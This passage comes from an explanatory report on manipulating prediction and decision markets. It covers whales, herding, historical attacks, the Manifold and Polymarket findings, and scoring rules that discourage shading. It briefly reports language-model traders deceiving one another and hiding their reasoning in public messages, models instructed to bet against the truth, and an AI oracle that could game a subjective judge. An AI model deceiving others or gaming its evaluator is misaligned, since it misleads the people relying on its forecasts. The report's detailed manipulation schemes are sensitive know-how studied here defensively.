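The formula holds only while the whale's share of the market stays the same. Well-informed traders in the simulation profited from the whale's presence, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But their argument depends on such profits drawing in new traders and leading traders to pay for better information, and the simulation allowed neither. If the profits attracted enough new money to double what the whale's opponents had, a whale's share would fall from 40% to 25%, and the error would fall from 4 cents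 to 2.5.

Whales also do more damage when other traders follow the price. Smart and colleagues gave the ordinary traders a tendency to herd, so each mixed the market price into its own valuation. With a whale holding 30% of the money, weak and moderate herding made little difference to how fast the price recovered. When traders relied on the price alone, the price recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

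Their equations imply that herding also makes the error larger. Suppose the ordinary traders learn quickly and the whale's valuation is again 10 cents too high. A whale with 30% of the money raises the price by 3 cents if nobody herds, and by about 4.6 cents if the others give half their weight to the price. If they give it all their weight, the whale has the only independent opinion, and the price rises by the full 10 cents.

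Following the price can be rational. Mendel and Shleifer (2010) show in *Chasing Noise* that rational traders with no information of their own sometimes mistake noise for information and trade on it. A few noise traders can then move prices further than their own money could.

Errors last longer when traders learn slowly. In the simulation, a trader that gives its old valuation 30% of the weight each round has removed 97% of a mistake after three rounds, on average, while one that gives it 90% has removed only 27%. If the foundation makes its decision before the mistake is corrected, later corrections come too late to help.

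How much a single trader can stake depends partly on the exchange. PredictIt, an older political market, limited each trader to $3,500 per market as of 2025. In 2024 Kalshi advertised trades of up to $100 million for corporations and investment firms.

### Can AI traders work out what others know?

Bob corrected the price because he could infer Alice's evidence from her trade. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can make such inferences. Three AI traders each received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then took turns trading through an automated market maker. Their combined information always settled the answer. In theory, rational traders would reach the right price in every version of the task, whatever the starting price.

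Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models and four levels of difficulty. In the median market at the two easier levels, the price of the correct answer ended close to $1. At the third level it ended at 73 cents, and at the hardest it ended at 50 cents, which is no better than guessing. The hardest level was a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see one another's faces but not their own, and have to work out whether their own is dirty from what the others do or don't do. People also struggle with this puzzle, and in most experiments they manage no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others know.

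The markets opened at 30, 50 or 70 cents, partly to imitate a price that someone had already manipulated. The opening price had no detectable effect on average, but it did have one at the hardest level. This fits the theory that traders can correct a false price only if they can work out the true one.

Most attempts to help the traders made no significant difference, including longer markets, public messages and instructions to plan ahead. Galanis also told traders in another 1,728 markets what had worked in the earlier ones, but that didn't help significantly either. The public messages were of limited use because the traders held back. In 99% of markets, they wrote less in public on average than in their private notes. Traders who had read about the earlier results also deceived the others more often.

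More capable models did better, mainly because fewer of their markets were completely wrong. In April 2026 Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right price more often at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often as the older models, but their prices tended to stay near 50 cents instead of moving strongly toward the wrong answer. This failure is safer because a decision maker can see from the price that the market hasn't found the answer. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

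### Why copies correct one another so little

Each of Galanis's traders knew something the others didn't. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of the same model, so copies can evidently pool different evidence. When forecasters all have the same evidence, only differences in judgement can correct an error, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The correlation between two forecasters' errors, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Averaging N forecasts removes the part of the error that is particular to each forecaster but leaves the part that they share. If every pair has the same correlation, the average is as accurate as that of

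N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it:

| Number of forecasters | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.4 | Worth, if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. In each trial, the copies traded on 50 questions, each with one true and one false answer. A single copy answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, so adding traders brought no measurable benefit.

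The correlation arises partly because models learn from much the same text and pick up the same misconceptions. Models of similar size from four developers still had a correlation of about 0.40. Preference optimization, a later stage of training, adds to the correlation. It trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, so separate runs of the model increasingly give the same answer.

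Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the training made it a better forecaster but made its copies less useful for checking one another.

These correlations may be higher than those in a real forecasting market because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, the kind of error that models share. But the choice of test can't explain the jump after preference optimization, since the questions were the same before and after.

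Mixing two model families, Llama and Qwen, made ten traders equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters, up from about 1.4. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, made them equivalent to only about 2.05, up from about 1.6, without any clear loss of accuracy.

Begin and colleagues also instructed some of the traders to identify the true answer and bet against it. The market was right 67.6% of the time with one such adversary among ten traders, 59.2% with five, and 59.6% with nine. A market with nine of ten traders trying to be wrong should do much worse than a coin flip. These small models probably carried out the instruction badly, so the result is little evidence of how a market would perform against capable adversaries.

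In another test, the experimenters' software cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the true answer was already above 65 cents. With nine adversaries, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. The adversaries held back only because the software stopped them, but Begin and colleagues describe them as deterring themselves because betting against a confident market is expensive. A trader with a large outside stake, like Alice, might bet most heavily when the price is against it.

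The adversaries at least faced some opponents that were trying to find the right answer. If training has given a model a tendency to favour one kind of project, every copy is likely to have it. If only these copies trade, the biased traders in Smart and colleagues' formula hold all the money, and the price is wrong by the full amount of their bias. None of the copies would trade to correct the price, because it would match their own forecasts.

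## What happened when people tried to manipulate prediction markets?

Several researchers have placed bets meant to move prices in prediction markets, to test how well other traders correct a false price. Others have studied traders who seemed to be trying to move prices for their own reasons. In most of the older cases, prices recovered within minutes, hours or days. But in the largest experiment, more than half of the distortion remained after two months.

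### Early attempts

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. Camerer paired each horse with a control, a horse with similar odds that received none of these bets. The bets visibly moved the odds. Other bettors then put slightly more money on the same horses, as if they had learned something from the bets, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

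It is hard to mislead bettors this way at a racetrack. Most of the money arrives just before the race, and a winning bet pays less if many others have backed the same horse. Someone with inside information would therefore wait until the last moment, so other bettors have little reason to think a large early bet reflects inside information. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) make this point in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, then study election markets, where a contract's payoff is fixed when a trader buys it, so an insider has less reason to wait.

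On 15 October 2004, the price for President Bush's re-election on TradeSports, an online exchange, fell from 54 to 10 within minutes. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall. About five minutes after the selling began, the effect was no longer statistically detectable. A smaller attack in September, which lowered the price by 13 points, took about 45 minutes to wear off.

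The October trader would have lost more than a tenth of the investment by buying the contracts back at once. But if the trader wanted publicity, the attack may have succeeded whether or not the price recovered. It involved only about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation in New York's election betting markets between 1880 and 1944. Political parties bet openly in these markets, and in 1916 people wagered $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. The search found 46 accusations, but only 19 concerned real bets meant to move the odds. The rest concerned fake bets between friends or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted.

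When newspapers accused Democrats of manipulating a presidential market, the Democratic candidate's price had typically jumped by about 12 points over two days, then fallen back. With state and city races included, the rise was smaller, but the price was still above its earlier range five days later. But these cases are a biased sample. A price jump that lasts looks like a response to news rather than manipulation, so newspapers may have missed the most successful attempts.

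To avoid guessing at traders' motives, one of the two researchers placed bets in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. The researcher planned 11 trades and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which candidate to back. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the markets. Most took place late in the evening, when few other traders were likely to be watching and it was hard to rule out that the buyer had heard some news.

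On average, the trades moved prices by about 4% of their value in half an hour. Half of this was gone within two hours, and all of it within twelve. But trades in the second half of the campaign moved prices by about 8%, and the effect took a full day to disappear.

Iowa ran two markets on the same election, one on who would win the most votes and one on each candidate's vote share. In seven of the trials, the researcher traded in only one market and used the other as a comparison. The price in the comparison market barely moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the bets for news. When the researcher traded in both markets at once, as someone with real information might, prices stayed about 2% higher for most of a day.

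### A trader who kept paying

Nearly all of these attacks were brief. But in 2012 a trader on Intrade, then the largest exchange for bets on the US presidential election, kept a price in place for hours by continuing to spend money. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every trade in this market, which identifies accounts by number but not by name.

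On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had standing offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71% of their $10 face value, and standing bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30%. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71% first had to buy all the Obama contracts on offer at those prices. Intrade's prices therefore hardly moved for several hours, while Obama's price rose on Betfair, a British exchange with almost identical contracts.

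Most of these offers came from one account. It spent over $375,000 in the 90 minutes after 7:30 p.m. and stopped at about 9 p.m., just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls. Obama's price on Intrade then jumped to the Betfair level. Over the whole campaign, the account lost nearly $6.9 million.

The account clearly affected the price, but it is unclear why its owner placed the bets. The owner may have believed that Romney would win. Someone who believed this should have bought Romney contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use. Rothschild and Sethi also consider whether the bets were insurance against stock market losses, but find this unlikely because share prices in 2012 did not respond to the candidates' prospects in the way that such insurance would require. They think it more plausible that the trader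 wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout by making the race look closer.

If so, $6.9 million was small compared with the cost of a presidential campaign. Other traders had an incentive to correct the price, and they eventually won the trader's money. But they couldn't move funds to the exchange at short notice, so on election day the price stayed where the trader wanted it for as long as the trader kept paying. A decision maker who checked the market that evening would have seen the wrong price.

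### Why a recovered price proves little

Most of these studies judge an attack by whether the price returned to its earlier level, which can mislead if news also moved the price. Suppose a manipulator pushes a contract from 50 cents to 55, and a week later it is back at 50. By this test, the attack failed. But if bad news that week would otherwise have lowered the price to 45, the full 5-cent distortion remains. If good news would have raised it to 55 anyway, other traders have overcorrected, leaving the price 5 cents lower than it would have been without the attack.

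A comparison price helps only if the manipulator did not affect it and it would otherwise have moved with the manipulated price. Betfair is an imperfect comparison because Obama's price there had already been 5 to 10 points above Intrade's for months. The two Iowa markets covered the same election, so traders in one could learn from prices in the other.

This problem also limits what we can learn from the 1999 state election in Berlin. Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004), in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, report evidence of manipulation in two separate markets on that election. This shows that people try to manipulate such markets when the prices can stand in for opinion polls, but it is harder to say how far the attempts moved the prices.

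When an experimenter randomly chooses which of many markets to push up and which to push down, the effects of news tend to cancel out, because news affects different markets in different ways. Eleven trades on one election are too few for this. With so few trades, an effect that is "no longer statistically significant" may still exist but be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

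### An experiment on 817 markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes an experiment large enough to measure lasting effects. It took place on Manifold, a website where users create their own markets on subjects such as elections, wars, sport and AI. Manifold had about 10,000 active users at the time, who traded in a currency called mana. They could buy mana with dollars and donate it to charity, but could not turn it back into cash.

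Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough contracts to raise the price by 5 percentage points in the first group, lowered it by 5 points in the second, and did nothing in the third. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and would have fallen to zero if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

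| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | set by the experimenters |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 |

Traders corrected a quarter of the distortion in the first week, but only about another 6% of it in the next three weeks. The estimates become less precise with time because news keeps moving prices in all the markets. It is therefore unclear how much further the gap closed in the second month, but the data rule out a full correction. The gap after 60 days was 5.9 points, excluding 46 markets whose questions had been settled by then.

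After a week, the raised markets were about 4.4 points higher than the untouched ones, and the lowered markets were about 3.1 points lower. Upward pushes may last longer, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why other traders stopped short

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the incomplete correction with a model of traders who dislike risk and disagree about the right price. When a manipulator buys, the price rises. Everyone else then finds the contract a little too expensive, and some of them sell, which lowers the price. But the manipulator keeps the bet, and the others will risk only so much money against it, so they stop selling before the price returns to its original level.

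One simulated market had 11 traders, whose estimates of the event's probability were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After a push from 50 to 55 cents, the price settled at about 53, so the traders had undone about 40% of it. With more traders, the correction was faster and more complete, because together they had more money to bet. It was also stronger when the traders had agreed on the right price beforehand.

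The correction was weaker when traders learned from the price, as the herding traders did in Smart and colleagues' simulation. In the extreme case, where traders adopted the market price as their belief, there was no correction.

This suggests that a market should recover faster if it has many traders, if they trade often, or if they can find an estimate elsewhere. The experiment points the same way. About 9% of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting website, and prices in those markets recovered about twice as much in the first week. For the other characteristics, Rasooly and Rozzi compared the upper half of markets with the lower half:

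| Characteristic of the market | Gap after a week, markets with more of it | Gap after a week, other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
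| Total trading so far | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The experimenters also did not randomly assign how busy each market was, so busy markets may differ in other ways, such as covering subjects on which people already agree. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, where an average of 56 people had traded, only 37% of the distortion disappeared in the first week.

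### Would real money have made a difference?

People might have corrected prices more carefully if they had been trading for cash rather than for charity and a place on a leaderboard. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in a second currency that users could exchange for dollars, less a 5% fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their experiment in 110 of these markets. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5, because their first paper was already circulating and a series of 5-point jumps might have looked suspicious.

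The gap therefore started at 8 points. It shrank over the following days, but prices in the raised markets stayed higher than in the lowered ones on all six days with complete data. Manifold then closed the cash markets, which ended the experiment.

Prices in the cash markets seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but those markets were also more active. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the correction was about 43% with cash and 51% with mana. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two. Still, cash prizes alone did not lead traders to remove the distortion quickly.

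### How far the result carries

The markets in the main experiment were small, with an average of 27 traders at the time of the bet. The bets were also cheap, since Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2. A trader who noticed the mispricing could earn very little by correcting it. In the cash markets, the average bet was about $16.

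Nobody in the experiment was using the prices to choose between options. A real decision could attract more traders and make them more suspicious, which would help correct a false price. But the decision would also give a manipulator a reason to keep trading, as the Intrade account did. Rasooly and Rozzi made a single bet in each market, and they think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts.

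They also doubt that large markets are necessarily safer from someone who moves the price by a given amount. Moving a price by 4 points in a market worth millions would be expensive, but moving it back would be just as expensive, and other traders might take such a costly bet as a sign that the buyer knows something. But a very large change may look so implausible that traders bet against it at once. The fall from 54 to 10 on TradeSports was of this kind and lasted only minutes. Nobody has yet run the experiment on the largest exchanges.

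The Iowa and Manifold results therefore don't necessarily conflict. Iowa's presidential markets had about a thousand active investors, trading on a question the whole country was following. A company's market on whether a project will finish on time would probably be more like a Manifold market, with a few dozen traders and no outside forecast to compare with the price.

When a decision depends on which of two projects has the higher price, the relevant result is the gap between raised and lowered markets. Suppose the foundation's markets put the battery project at 52% and desalination at 48%. Someone who wants desalination funded lowers the battery project's price by 5 points and raises desalination's by 5, which puts desalination 6 points ahead. If the prices recovered as they did on Manifold, desalination would still be ahead by about 3.5 points after a week and 1.6 points after two months.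 If the battery project had started with a 20-point lead, the same bets would not have changed the decision.

### Does a false price mislead the people who rely on it?

The harm from manipulation depends on how people respond to the price as well as on how accurate it is, because they may know how to correct for a distorted price or may ignore an accurate one. Laboratory experiments can test both the price's accuracy and people's response to it, because the experimenter knows the true value of each contract and decides who has a reason to manipulate the price.

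In *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders an incentive to push prices up. These traders offered to buy at higher prices, but the others expected this and changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market was as accurate as one without manipulators. The result fits the part of Hanson and Oprea's theory in which traders subtract a bias they know about.

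Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found the opposite in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*. Their manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about misleading people who used the market to make forecasts. They destroyed the market's ability to combine traders' information, and the people relying on its prices made worse forecasts.

The two experiments gave manipulators different resources and goals. A manipulator who also cares about trading profits will stop when the losses become too large, and the other traders can make money by betting against the bias. A manipulator who cares only about misleading others will continue until their money runs out. By Smart and colleagues' formula, such a trader with half the market's money could raise a 50-cent price to 75 cents. Even honest traders who know exactly what the manipulator is doing may not have enough money to stop it.

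In the experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, the damage came from managers trusting prices too little, even when nobody had manipulated the market. Suppose the foundation's two projects are accurately priced at 60% and 40%. If the foundation distrusts the prices and tosses a coin instead, the average chance of success falls from 60% to 50%. An opponent who wants to reduce the market's influence may therefore not need to move the price, because a believable rumour of manipulation could be enough.

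These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Rasooly and Rozzi note that a laboratory can usually run only a handful of markets and that the traders are mostly students betting on abstract facts, such as the number of balls in an urn. Students who have just read instructions about manipulators are also probably more alert to them than ordinary users of a forecast.

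### When the price makes the decision

The foundation could at least overrule a price that looked wrong, which would not be possible under futarchy, a form of government that Hanson proposed. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of success, such as national income, and markets would forecast that measure with and without each proposed policy. If the forecast is better with the policy, the policy becomes law. Hanson's slogan is that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Some cryptocurrency organisations have adopted versions of this system for their own decisions.

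A manipulator in such a system only has to keep the price on the desired side of the decision threshold during the period that determines the decision, without persuading anyone. Supporters of futarchy rely on other traders to bet against bad policies because they can profit by doing so. According to an argument made in 2026, the person making a proposal may be able to remove that profit, because they often control how the policy turns out.

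Suppose a contractor asks an organisation for a $100,000 fee to carry out a project. Doing the work properly costs the contractor $20,000 and guarantees success, while doing nothing guarantees failure. A prediction market contract pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the organisation will approve the project if the contract's price is above 50 cents. If it rejects the project, it cancels all trades. The contractor announces a standing offer to buy any number of contracts at 51 cents.

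Sceptics who expect the contractor to do nothing would like to sell. If they sell the contractor 100,000 contracts, the contractor pays them $51,000 and the project goes ahead. The contractor will then receive $100,000 if the project succeeds, so it does the $20,000 of work, and the sceptics lose 49 cents on every contract.

If the sceptics foresee this and stay out of the market, the contractor owns no contracts and has no reason to do the work, so the project goes ahead and fails. The contractor does the work only if others bet against the project. People who correctly expect the project to fail when nobody bets against it therefore cannot make money by betting heavily on failure.

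The sellers can make a small profit. The work is worth doing only if the contractor owns more than 20,000 contracts. As long as total sales stay below that number, the project fails and the sellers keep the 51 cents they received for each contract. This costs the contractor at most about $10,200, which is small compared with a fee of $100,000. Each seller also has to guess how much the others will sell, because they all lose money if total sales exceed 20,000.

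The argument assumes that the contractor has enough money. If sceptics can sell more contracts than the contractor can afford to buy, the price falls below 50 cents, the organisation rejects the project and nobody gains or loses on the cancelled trades. Sceptics who would be harmed by the project might do this, but people who trade only for profit would have no reason to. The argument also assumes that the organisation pays the fee whether or not the project succeeds. If it paid only for success, the contractor would do the work anyway.

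This argument is a deduction from incentives, and the numbers above are only an illustration. It shows that a temporary price can be a poor guide even when every trader is well informed, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such a plan. There are records of real trades from the attacks on TradeSports and Intrade, although the traders' motives are uncertain.

### When traders change the outcome itself

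The contractor's plan works because they can decide the outcome after other people have bet on it. Dai and colleagues' study of five-minute Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket provides the best evidence that traders do something similar in practice. A trader who held one of these contracts could tip the result by buying or selling Bitcoin just before it closed.

A false settlement price is harder to correct than a false forecast. If someone pushes the price of an election contract too high, a trader who knows better can sell it and profit when the votes are counted. But a trader who knows what Bitcoin is worth can't profit in the same way from a false price at settlement, because the Bitcoin contract pays according to that price. Other people push Bitcoin back to its proper value, but only seconds later, when the bet is over.

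Manipulation can be profitable even though the Bitcoin market is much larger than the market for these contracts, because the manipulator needs to move Bitcoin's price only slightly and for a moment. In a typical five-minute window, about $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, compared with about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. Suppose that buying $1 million of Bitcoin raises its price by 0.05%, and that the buyer then sells at the original price. The buyer loses at most $500, plus fees. If the purchase changes the result in the buyer's favor, and the buyer holds 20,000 contracts, they receive $20,000 instead of nothing.

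The timing of the trades fits this motive. In about 6% of windows, the two sides were almost equally likely to win just before the close, so a small push could decide the result. The jump in last-moment trading was about 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others. About a quarter of the resulting price movement was reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

Dai and colleagues picked out about 1,600 suspicious windows using only their last-moment trading, not the contract's price or result. These windows were more often at night or at weekends, when fewer people trade and a given purchase moves the price further. When the two sides had been almost level, the less likely side won in 65% of the suspicious windows where late trading favoured it, compared with 41% of normal windows.

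The late pushes don't fit well with hedging, a possible innocent explanation. A dealer who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But the dealer has almost nothing left to hedge once one side has a 90% to 100% chance of winning, and late pushes overturned about a third of those results too. A dealer would also probably buy gradually over the five minutes rather than in a single burst at the end.

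The suspected manipulators' gains came mostly from ordinary users, who lost nearly as much, $7.6 million, in the suspicious windows. Professional dealers lost $0.6 million in those windows but earned $3.1 million in the normal ones.

The findings also limit Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators make prices more accurate, because that argument assumes the manipulator cannot change what the contract is worth. In Dai and colleagues' model of the Bitcoin contracts, the manipulator's late trades replace some trades by informed traders, so the price of Bitcoin at settlement reveals less about its value. Bitcoin dealers are also more willing to trade, since a late order is less likely to come from someone who knows more than they do. Trading therefore becomes easier, which is a common measure of a market's health, even though prices carry less information.

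### What stopped it

Polymarket also offered a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract that settled in the same way. When it closed, last-moment trading on Binance rose by only about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the price showed no sign of reversing. Bitcoin usually moves further from its starting price over a longer period, so a small push is less likely to change the result. But if the price moves roughly at random, the typical change over fifteen minutes is only about 1.7 times that over five, so the longer period may not be the whole explanation.

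Polymarket's switch to an average price in August 2026 was a more direct test. The average covers 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds affects only a sixth of that period. Traders could have spread their purchases over the whole minute instead, but Dai and colleagues found no sign of this in the windows where it would have been most profitable.

The researchers also applied their method to the 79 days before the change and identified 921 accounts as manipulators, with gains of $7.4 million in the suspicious windows. In the 79 days after the change, the same accounts made only $8,000 in such windows. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new rule, because accounts chosen for their high profits in one period will include some that were just lucky, and those would probably do worse in the next period under any rule. The finding that late pushes stopped overturning results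 is better evidence of the rule's effect, because the researchers did not select the windows by who had won.

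## Which rules for scoring and deciding remove the reason to shade?

Polymarket stopped one kind of manipulation by changing how its contracts settle. A decision maker can also discourage shading by changing how it pays forecasters or how it chooses between options. Several of these rules leave a forecaster who wants a high score with nothing to gain from a false report. Fewer of them restrain a forecaster who cares about the outcome, and each has drawbacks that will make it unsuitable for some decisions.

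### Choosing at random

A forecaster can get a project rejected by giving it a falsely low forecast without hurting their score, because the foundation never tests the projects it rejects. Chen and colleagues prevent this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the forecaster's score by the chosen option's chance.

Suppose the foundation funds the battery project with probability d and desalination with probability 1 − d, where d depends on the reports. The forecaster believes that the chances of success are p₁ and p₂, and it reports r₁ and r₂. Its expected score is

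d × S(r₁, p₁)/d + (1 − d) × S(r₂, p₂)/(1 − d) = S(r₁, p₁) + S(r₂, p₂).

The probability d cancels out, so the forecaster can't gain by changing it. Its expected score is the same as if the foundation funded both projects and checked both forecasts. If the true chances are 60% and 20%, honest reports have an expected quadratic score of −0.24 − 0.16 = −0.40. Reporting 15% for the battery project used to carry no penalty, but now it lowers the expected score by 0.45², or about 0.20.

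The method works only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two forecasters disagree only about an option that the foundation is certain to reject. Any given report earns both the same expected score, so no payment can make each one strictly prefer to report its own belief.

The foundation has to accept some bad choices. If it funds the worse project 5% of the time, its average chance of success falls by 2 percentage points. It can make bad choices rarer, but only by risking larger payments. In a decision market that uses the logarithmic score multiplied by $100 and opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can normally lose at most about $69. If it takes an option that had a 5% chance of being chosen, it can lose about $1,386, and with a 1% chance about $6,931. The average payment stays the same because the large payments are rare. But the sponsor needs enough money to cover them,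 and the traders must not mind the risk.

A sponsor with a fixed budget can work out the smallest chance each option needs. It divides the largest payment it might owe for that option, before weighting, by the budget. Suppose the final prices are 60 cents for the battery project and 20 cents for desalination, and the budget is $1,000. The largest payments before weighting are about $18 for the battery project and $47 for desalination, so the projects need chances of at least 1.8% and 4.7%. The foundation can fund desalination 4.7% of the time and the battery project the other 95.3%.

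Making the promise believable is harder, because once the forecasts are in, the decision maker would rather take the best option than follow a random draw. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who prefers faster developers could not credibly promise to risk hiring a slower one. If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they can again talk down a developer without risking a loss. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact chances they give each option, and that training an AI system on very rare choices takes a huge amount of data.

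Chen and colleagues leave outside interests out of their model. Random choice does not remove such interests, but it ensures that acting on them lowers the forecaster's expected score. Suppose desalination has a 40% chance of success and the other project 60%, and a forecaster gains 0.02 if the foundation funds desalination. The foundation uses the mayor's version of the quadratic score, in which misreporting by x lowers the expected score by 2x², and funds the project with the better forecast 95% of the time. To reverse the order with the smallest loss, the forecaster would report about 50% for both projects, with desalination just ahead, and lose 0.04. This would raise desalination's chance of funding from 5% to 95%, for an expected gain of only 0.018. Shading would benefit the forecaster only if the projects' chances of success were within about 13 percentage points of each other.

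### What follows a choice and what the choice causes

An honest conditional forecast can mislead a decision maker who mistakes it for the effect of an option. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail. Extra care lowers the risk of death from 40% to 30% for frail patients and from 10% to 5% for the others. The staff can see who is frail and give extra care only to them. A forecaster who can't see who is frail will correctly say that patients who get extra care have a 30% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. A hospital that read these numbers as effects would conclude that extra care triples the risk of death.

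Boeken and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome. In a decision market, the assumption can fail even if prices alone determine the choice. Suppose traders will approve an expensive new headquarters only when they are optimistic about the company's sales. Approval is then a sign of good sales, so sales will be higher on average when the company builds than when it doesn't. An honest trader has to include this in the price, so the market may approve the headquarters even if building it wastes money.

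If the hospital gave extra care by coin toss, the correct forecasts would be 17.5% with it and 25% without it, and the difference would be the true average effect. Tossing a coin for only a few patients helps very little. If the hospital tossed a coin for 5% of patients and let the staff choose for the rest, the correct forecasts would be about 29% with extra care and 11% without it.

Dividing each score by the patient's chance of getting the care they received solves this problem too. A frail patient has only a 2.5% chance of going without extra care, so each one who does counts 40 times. Frail patients therefore have the same total weight in both groups, and the forecasts with the best expected score are again 17.5% and 25%. The hospital needs to know each patient's chance of getting extra care. In the headquarters example, the company would have to set the chances using only the published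 prices.

Scoring only the cases that a coin decided, without increasing the payments, would still get the right forecasts from an honest forecaster, but it would reduce how much a manipulator expects to lose. If 1% of cases count, a contractor who distorts a price to win a job expects to lose only a hundredth as much on the trades as if every case counted.

### Giving the forecaster a stake in the result

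The shares that Oesterheld and Conitzer propose give the forecaster a reason to recommend the best option. If the decision maker sells the shares at a rising price, they can also learn how good the forecaster thinks that option is from the number bought. Suppose a share pays $1 if the funded project succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. A forecaster who recommends the battery project and believes it has a 60% chance of success will buy 60 shares, because the 61st would cost 61 cents and have an expected payout of only 60 cents.

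The 60 shares cost $18.30 and are worth $36 on average, so the forecaster expects to make $17.70. If it persuaded the foundation to fund a project with a 20% chance, it would buy 20 shares and expect to make only $1.90. Othman and Sandholm's success bonus is a special case of this method. If the price rises smoothly, a forecaster who stops buying at price r earns half what that bonus pays for a report of r.

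The payment has to depend on everything the decision maker cares about. If the foundation pays only for success but also dislikes pollution, the forecaster will prefer a dirty project with a 61% chance of success to a clean one with a 60% chance.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests a way to award research grants without writing down these values in advance. The foundation would fund the project that an AI system recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the system according to how much better the recommended project turned out. This judgement can be entirely subjective, but the system then gains from recommending whatever will impress the judge.

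Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when the method is used with several experts, in general no expert may profit when the project goes badly, so experts can't bet against it as traders in a prediction market can. The decision maker also can't pay experts extra for evidence that changes the decision. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected value for the project, an expert must expect the same pay for either, even if one overturns the decision and the other adds nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay in advance according to how useful the expert's information is likely to be.

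Shares also restrain a forecaster with an interest in the outcome, because they make it bear part of the loss from a bad choice. Suppose the forecaster holds 1% of the value of whichever project the foundation funds, and a company offers it $1,000 to favour desalination. Even if it would use only understatement, it will accept only if the battery project is worth less than $100,000 more to the foundation than desalination is.

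Boeken and colleagues found a way to reward other accurate forecasts as well. The forecaster's reward is the decision maker's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a small accuracy score. Suppose the foundation knows that any two projects differ in expected utility by more than 0.1. If the accuracy score can never exceed 0.1, a forecaster who steers the foundation to a worse project loses more in expected utility than it can gain from the accuracy score. The foundation can therefore ask for an honest estimate of, say, the fire risk at the battery plant. But it must know the minimum difference in advance, and if that difference is tiny, the reward for accuracy must be tiny too.

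### Setting forecasters against each other

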